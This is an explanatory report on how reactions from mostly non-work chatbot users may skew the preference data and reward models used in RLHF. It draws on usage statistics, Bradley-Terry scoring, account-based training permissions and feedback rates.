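# How casual chatbot use shapes preference data and the reward models trained on it

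## How people's reactions become a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text that write a reply to whatever a person types. Training on text alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on judgments of its answers. Many of these judgments come from paid raters and ordinary users. Records of which of two answers a person preferred, or whether a person approved of a single answer, are called preference data. Developers use this data to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

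Most messages on ChatGPT, the largest consumer chatbot, are unrelated to work. But nurses, lawyers and engineers use the same systems, and so do people with a sick child or a tax debt. If the preference data comes mostly from people passing the time, the reward model's scores might come to favour answers that suit that use. This is plausible, but it depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

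### One comparison, from the screen to the chatbot

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a screen from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The user had asked for idioms related to gambling, and ChatGPT showed two lists side by side under the words "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." One list has ten idioms, the other has twelve and a short opening sentence, and they overlap a good deal ("break the bank" and "poker face" are in both). Neither is much better than the other, which Lambert takes as a sign of how noisy this kind of data can be.

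Suppose the user clicks on the longer list. Lambert notes that, depending on the product, a company may use such choices to train later models or only to see which of two models people like. If the click is used for training, the standard record has only three items, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It doesn't include the user's reason for choosing or the user's occupation.

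The reward model that learns from these records is usually a language model too, with an added part that turns its reading of the text into a single number. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the short list (A) a score of 1.5 and the long list (B) a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will pick the short list with probability 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. This user picked the long list, to which the model had given only 27%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 if the user had picked the short list. It then adjusts the model so that the long list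 scores higher and the short list lower. The push on the scores is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, so a less expected choice moves the scores more. The gap is 0.73 for this choice and would have been 0.27 for the short list.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct. An answer can win because the other one was worse, and Lambert stresses that the chosen answer often isn't correct in any absolute sense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a labeller may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

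If a hundred people judge the same pair and split 73 to 27, the formula's best-fitting difference in scores is 1. If they split evenly, it is zero. The difference reflects how opinion divides among the people who judged the pair, so a different group could produce a different one.

A single click hardly matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a family of freely available reward models on 26 million pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry objective. A reward model learns regularities from so many pairs. If people tend to choose answers with a friendly opening sentence, friendly openings will tend to score well, even on questions that nobody judged. Reward models are meant to generalize this way, since no company could ask people about every answer, but it also means that votes on gambling idioms could affect an answer about medicine.

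The last step uses the reward model to train the chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. In a version from Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated four answers to each prompt and trained the chatbot on the selected one. They did this for about 10,000 steps, with a penalty that kept the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started.

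### Where the judgments come from

A click on one of two lists is explicit feedback, a deliberate reaction to an answer. So is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Google also shows side-by-side answers now and then to people who use AI Studio, its workbench for developers. A lone thumb has no rejected answer to go with it, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply directly, and developers can instead train a model to predict how likely the reaction is. Han and colleagues did this with the heart that users of Meta's assistant can leave on a message. (They class the heart among implicit signals. But a user has to press and hold a message to leave one, which is about as deliberate as feedback gets.)

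Implicit feedback is user behaviour that a developer treats as a judgment, such as continuing the conversation, rephrasing the question or leaving. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Such signals are plentiful but hard to interpret, since people write again both when an answer delighted them and when it missed the point. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for implicit feedback in two large collections of real chats and tested whether a model could learn from what users had said in it. Performance improved on a test of short questions written by people for the purpose, but not on a test of longer and more complex ones. This is discouraging for professional use,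 to the extent that professional questions are long and complex.

Paid raters are a different population from casual users. They work from written instructions and often judge answers to questions they had no personal reason to ask. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, hires crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models. If so, the mix of people using the consumer app may matter less than it first appears, because much of the preference data comes from elsewhere.

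People also compare answers on public voting sites. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The last option lets voters record that neither answer was good, which they couldn't do if they had to pick one.

Software makes some judgments without a person involved at that point. AI judges are language models that compare answers on a developer's behalf. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked a comparatively small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. A second stage then filtered tens of millions of further pairs without human supervision. Automatic checks are simpler. A program compares a mathematical result with the known one, or runs the code that the chatbot wrote, so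 the result doesn't depend on which answer people prefer. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, and much professional work, such as writing a discharge letter or advising on a lease, has no known correct answer to check against.

Developers mix these sources. Nie and colleagues based the main reward on paid annotators' choices and supplemented it with predictions of user behaviour, because they found the behavioural data noisy even after heavy filtering. Han and colleagues weighted a helpfulness score from annotators at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3, then added the score for hearts at a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. The public record is vaguer for the big general assistants. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training information,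 along with a growing amount of synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data and says that chats may be used for training when a user leaves feedback or otherwise permits it. Neither document gives proportions, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Three ways a casual user base could skew the scores

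The contents of a preference dataset depend on which questions people ask, which answers they choose, and whether anyone records those choices. Each of these can skew the data. Suppose two people want to know the maximum dose of paracetamol. One is curious after watching a hospital drama, and the other is a nurse with a patient in the next room.

Prompt shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a difference between the questions in the training data and the questions the model later receives. For example, a curious person asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, while a nurse asks about a patient who weighs 41 kilograms, drinks heavily and already takes a cold remedy containing the same drug. Both might well agree on which of two answers to the nurse's question is better, but hardly anyone has been asking questions like it, so the reward model has to extrapolate from the others.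 Company rules can add to the imbalance. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company does not train on business customers' data by default. Prompt shift is not always harmful. If the same qualities make an answer good in both settings, and the reward model has learned those qualities, it will score answers to the nurse's questions properly despite having seen few of them. Where prompt shift does do harm, adding more examples of the missing kind of question should help.

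Preference shift means that different people prefer different answers to the same question. Suppose a curious person and a nurse both ask a chatbot, "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" Answer A gives the usual adult limit in two friendly sentences. Answer B gives the limit, the minimum interval between doses, the reasons to use a lower dose and the products that contain the drug under another name. The curious person picks A and the nurse picks B. Neither has made a mistake, because they need different things. But the data would look the same if A were wrong and only the nurse could tell. In that case the chatbot should give everybody the nurse's answer, whereas in the first case it would have to find out who is asking.

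More data from the same mixture does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the mixture more precise. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the standard method's assumption that a single reward function can represent everybody's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that Bradley-Terry training can behave like a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody chose for weighing people's interests against each other. One of the two askers is about to give the drug, and this fact would separate them, but it is hidden context that the reward model does not receive.

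Feedback selection is the tendency of some users, in some situations, to leave feedback more often than others. For example, a nurse may read an answer and go straight back to a patient, while someone who is just curious has time to press a heart. If nurses send 30 of every 100 messages but react a third as often as everyone else, they supply only one in eight of the reactions, and a developer who counted only messages would miss this. Real data show a similar pattern. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's assistant got a heart, and that the hearts clustered in "AI bonding", recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm way to end a chat.

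The reactions collected depend on the answer as well as on the user. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal, and that filtering the training data barely helped. A reply that withholds a dose until the user gives the patient's weight could plausibly score low for the same reason.

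These skews are not inevitable, because developers can choose which conversations to train on. Nie and colleagues sampled conversations to match either the real mix or targets set in advance, and limited each AI character to at most 3% of the data, however popular it was. A developer of a general assistant could similarly control the share of medical questions.

### Non-work is not the same as casual

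Four categories of chatbot use are easy to confuse. Non-work use covers every message unrelated to a job, including those about health, money and study as well as leisure. Casual use is the part of non-work use where little depends on the answer, such as questions about recipes, trivia or gambling idioms. Companionship means talking to a chatbot for company, emotional closeness or role-play, and it makes up a small part of non-work use on general assistants. High-stakes use is any use in which a wrong answer can do serious harm, and it overlaps with the other three. For example, a father's question about how much paracetamol to give a feverish child is non-work but high-stakes, whereas an office manager's request to polish a team lunch invitation is work but low-stakes. A companionship conversation can become high-stakes within a single message if the user mentions suicide.

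OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier, and that the company had not made this use a primary focus. Some non-work messages therefore come from people with good reason to want a careful answer, though they may be less able than a professional such as a nurse to recognise one. So a large share of non-work messages does not by itself show that the preference data are frivolous.

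A fair test of the worry would compare two reward models that differ only in their training data. One would be trained on comparisons in the proportions that a casual user base supplies, and the other on the same number of comparisons from professional and high-stakes use. Both would then score pairs of answers to questions from hospital wards, law offices and worried parents, for which qualified people had already decided the better answer. The test would show whether the first model favours the worse answer more often, and whether a chatbot trained on its scores gives worse answers to the people who asked.

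## What usage logs show about work, leisure and companionship

By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). About two-thirds of the messages that adults sent from personal accounts that month were unrelated to a job. The public figures sort messages by purpose and topic but don't measure how much depends on the answer, so they can't establish whether most of the traffic is casual.

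The main source is OpenAI Signals, a dataset that the company's economists update from time to time. The latest version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026.

### How a message gets its label

A language model classifies the messages, and no person reads them. The model receives each message along with earlier ones from the same conversation and answers a fixed set of questions, which OpenAI publishes. One question is whether the user's last message seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment", and the model must answer 1 (work) or 0 (not work). The instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as the example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as the example of non-work. The question has no third option, so a student's essay, a question about a tax debt and a chat about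 football all get a 0.

The classifier also cannot identify who is asking. When OpenAI's economists first used these instructions, in 2025, they gave it up to ten earlier messages but not the user's education or occupation. If the nurse from the earlier example opens a new chat and types "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", the classifier will probably label the message non-work. It would probably label the same message work if the nurse had first pasted in a patient's drug chart. The non-work figure must therefore include some professional use that neither the classifier nor a reward model can detect.

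*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, offers a partial check on how well this kind of labelling agrees with human judgment. One classifier sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and its labels were compared with human labels for 194 conversations. Agreement was good, at 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A second classifier, which sorted conversations by whether the user was asking for something, having something done or just expressing themselves, did worse, at 0.55. When it chose "expressing", it was right only about a third of the time. Other data might give different results, but figures for work seem much more trustworthy than figures for self-expression.

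Other researchers have started to borrow OpenAI's definition. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for instance, reuses the work question almost word for word on Australian chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. If such studies find similar results to OpenAI's, that is some evidence about how people use chatbots, but not that the definition is good, since they all share it.

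OpenAI separately assigns each message exactly one of 23 detailed labels, such as "cooking and recipes" or "computer programming", and groups these labels into seven topics. Neither the work labels nor the topic labels indicate what would happen if the chatbot's answer were wrong.

### The falling share of work

Luis Rijo, who writes for the advertising trade site PPC Land, went through all 24 spreadsheets in the October release. The table shows the main changes he reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). The first row comes from the work question and the others from the topic question, so the rows overlap.

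| Share of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Most of the rest is people looking things up, which *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts at about one message in five. The remaining messages, roughly a sixth, are either self-expression, which includes small talk, or are unclear or fit no other topic.

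The split also varies by plan. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that about three-quarters of messages on the Free plan were non-work in September 2026, compared with 57.6% on Go, a paid plan with ads. A company that collected reactions mainly from free users would therefore start with a smaller share of work messages than the headline figure suggests.

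People can use ChatGPT more for work even as work's share of messages falls. The clearest numbers come from the earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It found that work messages multiplied by 3.4 and non-work messages by 8 in the year to June 2025. At those rates, 47 work messages and 53 others become about 160 and 424 a year later, so work's share drops from 47% to 27%.

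A developer who builds preference data from a fixed number of randomly drawn conversations will get fewer professional ones as their share falls, but a developer who searches for professional conversations has more to choose from than before.

Some of the decline may also come from people moving their work elsewhere. Signals leaves out Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent, so the messages of programmers who switched to it would be missing from the data. But technical help fell by only 8.9 percentage points, so even if all of those messages were for work, they would account for less than half of the 19.4-point fall in work's share. Some work may also have moved to business accounts. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) notes that enthusiasts who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy business subscriptions. The employee's work messages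 then disappear from the consumer data while the personal ones stay, so work's share falls even though nobody has changed what they use a chatbot for.

The work that remains on personal accounts is changing too. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions is now the most common work activity in the United States, at 21.6% of work messages. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% within a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Work use is therefore moving away from tasks that a program can check, such as code, and towards tasks that depend on someone's judgment.

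### Two series that do not join up

The 2025 study and Signals 3.0 both cover personal ChatGPT accounts, use the same written questions and overlap in time. In the 2025 study, the share of non-work messages rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. In Signals 3.0, it was 48.4% in July 2024 and 67.8% in September 2026.

The two series measure non-work use of ChatGPT differently, and their figures for the summer of 2024, taken only a month apart, already differ by almost five points. Joining the end of the first series to the end of the second would show non-work use falling by five points after June 2025, but most or all of that fall would come from the change in measure.

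Rijo explains that version 3.0 raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. The larger sample can't explain the gap by itself. Even with the 100,000 messages used in the first Signals release, chance would rarely move a figure near 50% by more than about 0.3 points. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy, but the effect on a worldwide monthly total should be small. More likely, the gap comes from which messages OpenAI sampled, how it weighted them, or which model applied the instructions. The restatement also changed the topic figures. Southern notes that the rise in information-seeking is smaller than in the earlier data.

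The 2025 study, the first Signals release and version 3.0 all show work's share declining over the months they cover, so the direction of change is much more reliable than the exact share. The figures to use for the current mix are 32.2% work and 67.8% non-work, but comparisons over time should stay within one series.

### How much of it is companionship

In the 2025 study, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* lists both among the uses that are rarer than people think, along with programming at 4.2%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, even 0.4% is 10 million messages.

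Adding up OpenAI's relationships and role-play labels to measure companionship would count some people who only want advice and miss some who want company. OpenAI's examples for the relationships label include someone who doesn't know what to do because "My wife is mad at me" and someone wondering how to celebrate a tenth anniversary. Both are asking for advice. The role-play label covers "I want you to be my AI girlfriend", but also a request that ChatGPT act as dungeon master in a fantasy game. "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" goes under a third label, for greetings and small talk. The classifier also labels one message at a time, so if a lonely person chats for an hour and then asks what to cook, that question counts as a message about recipes.

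OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%), and describes expressing as usually involving reflection, exploration and play. This last category is broader than companionship. The instructions define it as any message that asks for neither information nor a task, which would seem to include "thanks, that worked" after a spreadsheet formula. Expressing is also the category that had poor accuracy in the four-country study.

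Anthropic's 2025 study of emotional use found similarly small shares for Claude. Emotional conversations, including advice and coaching, made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

All these numbers are from 2025, and they may have gone up. In the September 2026 data, self-expression and unclassifiable messages together make up roughly a sixth of the total, and Rijo says that people use ChatGPT more for chatting than they did two years ago. Unclassifiable messages could be a large part of that sixth, so it is a loose upper limit on the self-expression topic, not an estimate of companionship. Still, it would be unwise to quote 0.4% as a current figure.

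None of this applies to products built for companionship. People open Meta's AI characters, which Nie and colleagues trained partly on user behaviour, to talk to a character, so role-play must be a far larger part of the traffic there. Findings about user reactions on such a product may not hold for a general assistant.

### Messages, conversations, tokens and people

The figures so far mostly count messages. Other units give different answers from the same behaviour, and studies don't always use the same one.

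Anthropic's share for role-play counts conversations. It could be a good deal higher if it counted messages, because people tend to stay longer in a story than in a question about a recipe. As an invented example, if 5 of every 1,000 conversations were role-play and ran to 100 messages each, while the other 995 ran to 10, role-play would make up 0.5% of conversations but 4.8% of messages (500 of 10,450).

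Counting tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure and bill text, instead of messages gives more weight to professional use. If a recipe question and its answer take 500 tokens and a review of a long contract takes 25,000, the contract review counts as much as fifty recipe questions. Professional use could easily make up a minority of messages but a majority of tokens, and coding agents, which read whole folders of files, would widen the difference.

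Users can't be divided neatly into work and non-work, because many do both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) reports that over a quarter of American workers use ChatGPT for work, including 45% of those with postgraduate degrees. Webster's *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (2026) puts the number of Americans who use AI at work at 86 million and says that most of them also use it at home. The 2025 study found that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from existing users, who asked about more parts of their lives the longer they stayed.

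This overlap changes the worry that casual users will outvote professionals, because the same person can be both. A nurse who asks about a drug interaction on Tuesday may ask for help with a birthday poem on Saturday. Prompt shift would remain a problem, because there would still be more votes on poems than on drug interactions. Preference shift, however, would depend more on the occasion than on the person. The nurse might choose the short, friendly answer on Saturday and the long, careful one on Tuesday. If a developer tried to correct for this by giving more weight to nurses, some of that weight would go to their preferences about poems.

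The most relevant unit for a reward model is the comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry objective, each pair of answers normally counts once, whatever their length. Of the published units, messages are the closest to comparisons, since a user reacts to one answer at a time. A token count would overstate how much professional use contributes. A count of people would matter if a developer limited the number of comparisons from each user, which would stop the most active users from dominating.

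### Business accounts and other assistants

Signals covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says that the data "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases" because it excludes enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that the data also understates study because it excludes education products.

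Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that comes with Microsoft's office software. They estimate that between 82% and 89% of its use is for work and about 10% is personal. In a sample of 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, a little over 2% were informal exchange or entertainment, and almost 60% were requests for information or for polishing existing text.

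Judging by the gap between 10% and 2%, most personal use of an office assistant doesn't seem to be entertainment either. But one can't simply subtract the two figures, because they come from different classifications and about 8% of prompts were ambiguous or fell outside the main groups.

The effect of including business accounts depends on how many messages they send. Suppose that 85% of business messages are for work, as on Microsoft's assistant, and that the share for consumer messages stays at 32.2%. With 20 business messages for every 100 consumer messages, work would make up 41% of the total. With about 51, it would make up half. OpenAI's consumer data don't show which ratio is closer to the truth, and coding agents make messages harder to count. A programmer may give one instruction that sets off hundreds of automatic steps, and it isn't obvious whether this is one message or hundreds.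 The same problem applies to traffic through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products.

Claude has a different mix of uses. Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, put personal use at 35% of conversations in November 2025 and 42% in February 2026. Anthropic counts coursework separately, so its "personal" category is narrower than OpenAI's "non-work", and the 42% isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 67.8%. Personal use is rising on both products, but a claim about what "chatbot users" want applies only to the product, period and counting method behind it.

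### Personal questions with serious consequences

The topic labels give a rough idea of how much non-work use is high-stakes. In the 2025 study, 5.7% of all messages fell under health, fitness, beauty and self-care, which at 2.5 billion messages a day is over 140 million. Many of these will have been trivial. OpenAI's own examples for the label include how to do one's eyebrows and how to improve cardio fitness. But it is also where a question about chest pain would probably go. If only one in fifty concerned something that could seriously hurt a person who got a bad answer, there would be nearly three million of them a day. (One in fifty is a guess. OpenAI's labels don't separate eyebrows from chest pain.)

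The more recent data, from Signals 3.0, group health with how-to advice, tutoring and creative ideas under practical guidance. That topic as a whole rose to 28.1%, but the data don't show how much health contributed.

Money and law have no labels of their own. A tenant's question about whether a landlord may keep the deposit could be labeled how-to advice or specific information, along with questions about which song contains a certain line. One of OpenAI's examples of an "asking" message is about what to look for when choosing a health plan. For an employee choosing family coverage, this is a non-work message, yet thousands of dollars depend on the choice.

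Tutoring and teaching, another large group, made up 10.2% of messages in the 2025 study. Little of this use could cause serious harm, but it isn't idle either. A pleasant but wrong answer would leave someone revising for an exam worse off than no answer. Students and professionals may want similar things from a chatbot: correct facts, visible reasoning, and a warning when something is uncertain.

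Work messages often come from people who aren't experts in what they are asking about. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users. Of the messages about tasks that belong to a particular occupation, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the user's own. These made up 16.8% of all work messages, because many work tasks, such as writing an email, don't belong to any one occupation. The company's examples include a small-business owner who reviews a contract. This counts as professional use, since a lawyer could judge the answer by a lawyer's standards. But the owner can't, and if ChatGPT offers two versions, the owner may well choose the clearer one even if the other caught a bad clause.

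So a larger share of work messages would not automatically give a developer better judgments. The owner with the contract and the father with a feverish child both need an expert's answer, and neither can reliably recognise one. Signals classes the owner's question as work and the father's as non-work, so a developer who gave extra weight to all work messages would count the owner's vote more and the father's less, without making either a better judge.

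Non-work messages are clearly the majority on personal ChatGPT accounts. Casual messages may be a majority too, since plenty of the looking-up, image-making and practical guidance must be light-hearted, along with some of the writing. But this is an impression from the labels. To measure it, researchers would have to use the classifier to rate how much harm a wrong answer could do, and check the results against the judgment of doctors, lawyers and other qualified people.

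### From usage to training data

A reward model learns from the data that developers select, so even a perfect count of what people ask wouldn't show what the model was trained on. Because Signals leaves out business accounts and people who opted out of training, its sample is probably closer to the pool of conversations that OpenAI may train on than to everything people do with its models. But Signals doesn't record whether a user reacted to an answer, whether the reaction entered a preference dataset, or how much weight it had there.

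Each of these steps could change the proportions. UNU notes that satisfaction in the 2025 study was higher for personal topics than for technical help, so personal use might make up a larger share of approving reactions than of messages. A developer's sampling could change the mix much more. If OpenAI drew the same number of comparisons from each of its seven topics, technical help would supply about 14% of the data, three times its share of messages, and self-expression, which includes small talk and role-play, would supply another 14%.

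## Which conversations and reactions can reach training

Whether OpenAI may train on a conversation depends partly on the type of account. If a nurse asks about a drug dose on a hospital's business account, OpenAI does not train on the conversation by default. It may train on the same question asked from a personal account unless the nurse has opted out. To produce preference data, somebody also has to react to the answer, and the people who react may differ from the people who ask.

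### Permission depends on the account

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how people use their assistants, and their rules on training follow a similar pattern.

| Product | May the company train on ordinary conversations? | How to change this | What a feedback click does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex for individuals | Yes, by default | The user can opt out, which covers new conversations | Opens the whole conversation to training, even after an opt-out |
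| ChatGPT for organisations, and the API | No, by default | The organisation can opt in | API customers can share a conversation by clicking a thumbs-down, if their organisation has enabled this |
| Claude for individuals | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | The user can change the setting, delete the conversation or use an incognito chat | Opens the whole conversation to training, whatever the setting |
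| Claude for organisations | No, by default | The customer can give permission | Opens the whole conversation to training |

In 2024, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default, although clicking thumbs up or thumbs down was an exception, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you*. The company now presents training as each user's choice. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the same terms as training by default with an opt-out in *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions*. The difference matters because many people never change their settings.

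According to its *How do you use personal data in model training*, Anthropic also reserves the right to train on conversations flagged for safety review. The stated purpose is to detect breaches of its usage policy and enforce it, which is different from teaching Claude what people like.

When people or organisations have not agreed to training, their conversations reach it mainly through the feedback button. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* says this applies to commercial customers too. Suppose users rate ten of 1,000 conversations on personal accounts that allow training, and ten of 1,000 on a law firm's Claude accounts. Anthropic may then train on all 1,000 personal conversations but only on the ten rated ones from the firm. Both groups supply the same amount of explicit feedback, but the personal accounts can supply implicit feedback from 100 times as many conversations.

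At least for Claude, the rules therefore skew implicit feedback towards consumers much more than they skew explicit feedback. OpenAI offers business customers a narrower route, letting API customers opt in by leaving feedback in the Playground, a web page where developers try out its models. The button OpenAI describes there is a thumbs-down, so developers can use it only to report bad answers. Clicking it gives them the option of sharing the conversation so far, including any uploaded files.

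The effect grows over time. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* sets a retention period of five years for feedback and 30 days for the conversations of users who don't allow training. After a month, the conversations still available from these users are mostly the ones they rated.

### What the rules remove from professional use

How much excluding business accounts lowers the share of work-related messages depends on how many messages those accounts send. In the earlier example, with 20 business messages for every 100 personal ones, work made up 41% of all messages but only 32% of those the company may train on by default.

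The missing work conversations may also differ from those that remain. Employers who handle medical records or client files have a strong reason to buy a business subscription, and people who handle such files on personal accounts have a strong reason to opt out. The remaining work conversations would then contain more emails and fewer discharge letters. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, counting work messages would not reveal the difference.

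The Signals sample probably resembles the pool of chats that OpenAI may train on, because both leave out business accounts and users who opted out. This is an inference from the notes that Rijo quotes, and OpenAI doesn't describe the sample that way.

The pool eligible for training differs from what Signals covers in at least one large way. Signals leaves out Codex, but OpenAI may train on the tasks that individuals give Codex. Many of those individuals must be professional programmers, so the technical share of the eligible pool is higher than the 4.6% of ChatGPT messages that Signals classifies as technical help, possibly much higher.

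Good privacy practices also add to the problem of hidden context. OpenAI (2025) describes separating conversations from user accounts and filtering out identifying information before training. Anthropic likewise removes the link between feedback and the user's ID. If an account shows that its owner works on a hospital ward, that fact is separated from the conversation unless the company first attaches it in some anonymous form. A label such as "medical question" would be easier to keep because it describes the text, not the person.

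Anthropic also excludes from its feedback records the raw content that Claude fetches from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied it into the chat. Suppose a lawyer asks Claude to check a lease stored in Drive and clicks the thumbs-down because the answer misses a break clause. The record would contain the question, the answer and the thumbs-down, but not the lease, so neither a paid rater nor an AI judge could later check whether the lawyer was right. They could check a complaint about a birthday poem against the poem itself, because all of it is in the chat.

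### Few people click

Few rates of explicit feedback have been published, and the clearest is still from Meta's assistant, where 0.1% of messages got a heart. The low figure fits what researchers had assumed about earlier chatbots. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, a 2023 paper on social chatbots, says developers mostly collected ratings from crowdworkers because ordinary users were expected to find rating a burden or to rate unreliably.

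A rate of 0.1% still produces a lot of data. If ChatGPT users reacted as often as Meta's, 2.5 billion messages a day would bring in 2.5 million reactions. In under eleven days, the total would exceed the 26 million comparisons used to train the Skywork reward models, although a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is worth less than a comparison of two answers. If technical help made up 5% of messages and the people asking for it reacted a fifth as often as everyone else, they would still leave about 25,000 reactions a day, or nine million a year.

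So a large company can still get enough professional reactions despite feedback selection, as long as it doesn't sample reactions at random. A smaller developer has fewer reactions to choose from, since a service with a hundred-thousandth of the traffic would get a technical reaction about once every four days.

Professional tools can sometimes collect judgments without asking users for a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on coding assistants, describes how developers of autocomplete tools count the suggestions that programmers accept, which gives them a judgment on every suggestion. This doesn't work for conversational assistants, because a programmer may learn from an explanation without accepting anything. The paper proposes inferring satisfaction from the programmer's next prompt instead. If such methods work, people using assistants for work could supply as much implicit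 feedback as those using them for leisure, provided that the permission rules allow companies to train on it.

The design of the button also limits what users can express. *Constraining Participation* (2024) examines this problem in the feedback features of chatbot interfaces. A thumbs-down on an answer about paracetamol could mean that the dose was wrong, the tone was cold, or the answer was too long to read at a patient's bedside. The button doesn't record the reason, which is often the valuable part of an expert's feedback.

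### Reading satisfaction from the next message

The 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* includes a measure of satisfaction that doesn't rely on clicks. A language model reads the user's next message in the same conversation and labels the exchange good, bad or unknown. "Thanks, that worked" would presumably count as good, and "no, I asked for the 2024 figures" as bad.

By July 2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, but the ratio varied a lot by topic. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the study, lists ratios of over 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* puts the last two together at about 2 to 1, which is a fair rounding for the pair but a little low for technical help.

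Despite the gap between 7 and 2.7, personal chat would not fill a dataset of approvals. The table below uses the topic shares from the same study and assumes that the overall ratio is 4 to 1 and that clear reactions are equally common in every topic.

| Topic | Share of messages | Good exchanges per bad one | Resulting share of good exchanges | Resulting share of bad exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
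| Self-expression | 2.4% | 7 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Technical help | 5% | 2.7 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Images and other media | 7% | 1.7 | 5.5% | 13.0% |

A ratio of 7 to 1 means that 87.5% of the clear reactions are good, and a ratio of 2.7 to 1 means that 73% are. These percentages are much closer together than the ratios, so keeping only approvals would lower technical help's share from 5% to 4.6%, and keeping only complaints would raise it to 6.8%. If feedback skews the mix of topics badly, the more likely cause is a difference in how often people react at all, which these ratios don't measure.

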